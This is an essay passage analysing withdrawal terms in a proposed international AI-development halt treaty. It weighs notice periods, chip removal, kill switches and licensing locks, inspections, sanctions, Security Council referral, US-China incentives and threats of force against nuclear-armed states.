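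Whether short notice or a year's notice is better depends on how well chip controls work. If they work well, the rival that Finke fears is unlikely to appear, and short notice would mostly help a member that wants to start a race itself. If chips get past the controls, a year's notice could leave cautious states waiting while a less cautious one catches up. Finke's recommendation assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power.

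### A state that keeps its chips

Both proposals would let members keep large data centres for permitted work, such as running existing AI models. A state could use many of the same chips for training. If it had its data and code ready, it might resume training within days of deciding to.

Finke's terms would allow that state to wait four months and then restart at full scale. The other members would at least have four months' warning, and could restart at about the same time if they gave notice promptly.

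Under MIRI's terms, a state would have to give up its chips before leaving the agreement. If it complied, the halt would be well protected. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. A single departing state could recover sooner if others were willing to supply it.

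The twelve months would protect nobody if the state refused to hand over its chips, because a government ready to break the halt can ignore a notice period of any length. North Korea expelled its inspectors before it announced its second withdrawal, and then claimed to owe one day's notice. The extra eight months in MIRI's draft are therefore useful mainly if the state cooperates, or if other members can disable its chips without its help.

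Restrictions on how members connect their chips could gain some time. According to the annotations to MIRI's first draft, training with 2025 methods required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Members could therefore limit permitted data centres to slow cables. To train a large model, a state would have to rewire its data centres, either in front of the inspectors or after expelling them, and both would alert the other members.

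### Measures that would make leaving slower or costlier

A duty to remove chips would most burden states that import them and could not replace what they gave up. The annotated draft addresses the possibility that a country might join, build a chip industry with other members' help and then leave. The agency would therefore have to assess the risk of the recipient withdrawing before it approved a transfer of chipmaking equipment between members. This would slow a future exit, but states that the agency refused would have less reason to stay.

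Scher and colleagues mention three ways to put members' chips under joint control, though they include none of them in the draft:

- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.
- Manufacturers could build new chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries, which could stop approving a state that left.
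- Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the equipment if its owner withdrew.

Kill switches and locks could bind any state that accepted them, including the United States and China, even if it refused to cooperate when it left. But they would be hard to build. The annotated draft cites an estimate that ideal mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. That estimate assumes that a state would tamper in secret for fear of being caught. A state that had openly left could take its time dismantling the chips, so the other members would need stronger mechanisms or would have to act as soon as it gave notice.

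Locks that need regular approval have an advantage over kill switches, because a state might block a shutdown signal by disconnecting its data centre, but disconnecting it would not renew an expired licence. Locks would apply only to new chips, so older ones would remain usable until they wore out or became obsolete. Data centres in third countries would suit states that already rent much of their computing power abroad, but a great power would be unlikely to put its most important computers where a smaller country could seize them.

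Inspections could also continue after a state leaves, as the European Union proposed for nuclear facilities in 2005. MIRI's draft relies instead on certifying, before the state leaves, that it has no dangerous capability, and afterwards on intelligence from the remaining members. Later inspections would help a state that left over cost or sovereignty show that it was not training. A state that wanted to race would refuse them, as Iran has refused inspections while still a member of the NPT. Suppliers could make inspection a condition of sale, but this would again bind mainly importers.

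Cutting off the supply of new chips would affect almost every country, since very few could make advanced chips alone. It would work slowly, because the chips a state already had would keep running for years. It could limit a long programme but would not stop a state from using its existing data centres for one large training run. Governments that expected a cut-off might also stockpile chips before giving notice of withdrawal.

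Sanctions would put pressure on states that depend on trade with the remaining members. MIRI suggests import bans on AI services from countries outside the agreement, which would reduce the commercial reward for leaving. Sanctions are less effective against a government that puts its own survival first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program.

Automatic referral would send every notice of withdrawal to the Security Council without a vote. This would prevent delays like the one in Iran's case, where the IAEA board made a finding against Iran in June 2025 but did not refer it to the Council until September 2026. MIRI's draft agreement requires a member to answer another's concern within five days, but does not refer withdrawals automatically. But referral would do little to deter a state that has a veto or is protected by a state that has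 one.

The members could avoid a Security Council veto by writing the penalties into the agreement. Restrictions on trade in chips, for example, could begin automatically when a state refused to give up its hardware, and continue until the other members voted to lift them. UN sanctions on Iran returned through a similar mechanism in 2025. But governments would still have to enforce the penalties, and some might not. Russia and China, for example, do not recognise the restored sanctions on Iran.

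### The United States and China

China depends less on foreign suppliers than most countries do, and is trying to replace those it still needs. According to MIRI's post, its progress is slow because modern chips are so complex. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, which weakens the threat of a later cut-off. If a halt allowed China to buy them again, China would have more to lose by leaving, but it would also have more computing power if it left.

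The United States depends on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands for important parts of the chip supply chain. In principle, they could refuse to supply it after it left an agreement, but it is an ally they rely on for their security, and American companies would keep using the chips they already had. The United States could probably also put more pressure on them than they could put on it.

Other countries could not easily keep a halt going if either the United States or China left. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States would therefore have strong reasons to restart AI development if China left an agreement, and China would have at least as much reason if the United States left. Each country's main deterrent against the other leaving is probably the expectation that it would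 restart in response.

Joint control of chips could strengthen an AI agreement, because it would let each power slow the other without restarting a race. But each would have to trust the other not to shut off its chips in a dispute over Taiwan or trade. A chip licence that expires might be easier to accept than a permanent shutdown, since a mistake could be reversed. Still, both countries use AI chips widely in business and government, and neither would readily let a rival control them.

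### The threat of force against a nuclear power

One objection to Article XII is that nobody would believe a threat to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. An actual attack could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. The objection applies most strongly to the United States and China, but also to Russia and several smaller nuclear powers.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against a grave threat whether or not a treaty mentions it. They argue that stating this openly makes deterrence clearer and lets the agreement limit force and require a review. They regard attacks as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, but expect leaders who understand the danger to be willing to launch them. According to MIRI's summary, verification, dispute resolution and an orderly way to withdraw should also make war less likely.

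This is a reasonable case for writing down rules that governments might otherwise improvise, but it does less to make the threat believable. The military precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. An American president might risk nuclear war to stop a project that seemed certain to kill everyone, but the evidence would rarely be that clear. A government that withdrew and restarted its project would presumably disagree about the danger and see the attack as aggression.

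Two other features of the draft could make a crisis more dangerous. The attacking state decides whether the evidence is credible, and the council reviews that decision only afterwards. Members also have to gather their chips in declared facilities, which makes the chips easier to strike. The annotations present this as an advantage, citing Iran, which had agreed to enrich uranium at only two sites. Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. A government deciding whether to join might see the same example as a reason to hide some of its chips.

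The threat of force could also discourage states from leaving openly. A state that gave notice would spend a year handing over its chips, and could be attacked if others suspected it of hiding some. A government that had decided to race might therefore think it safer to train AI in secret. Withdrawal under Article XV would appeal most to governments willing to live without advanced AI, and their departure would worry the others least.
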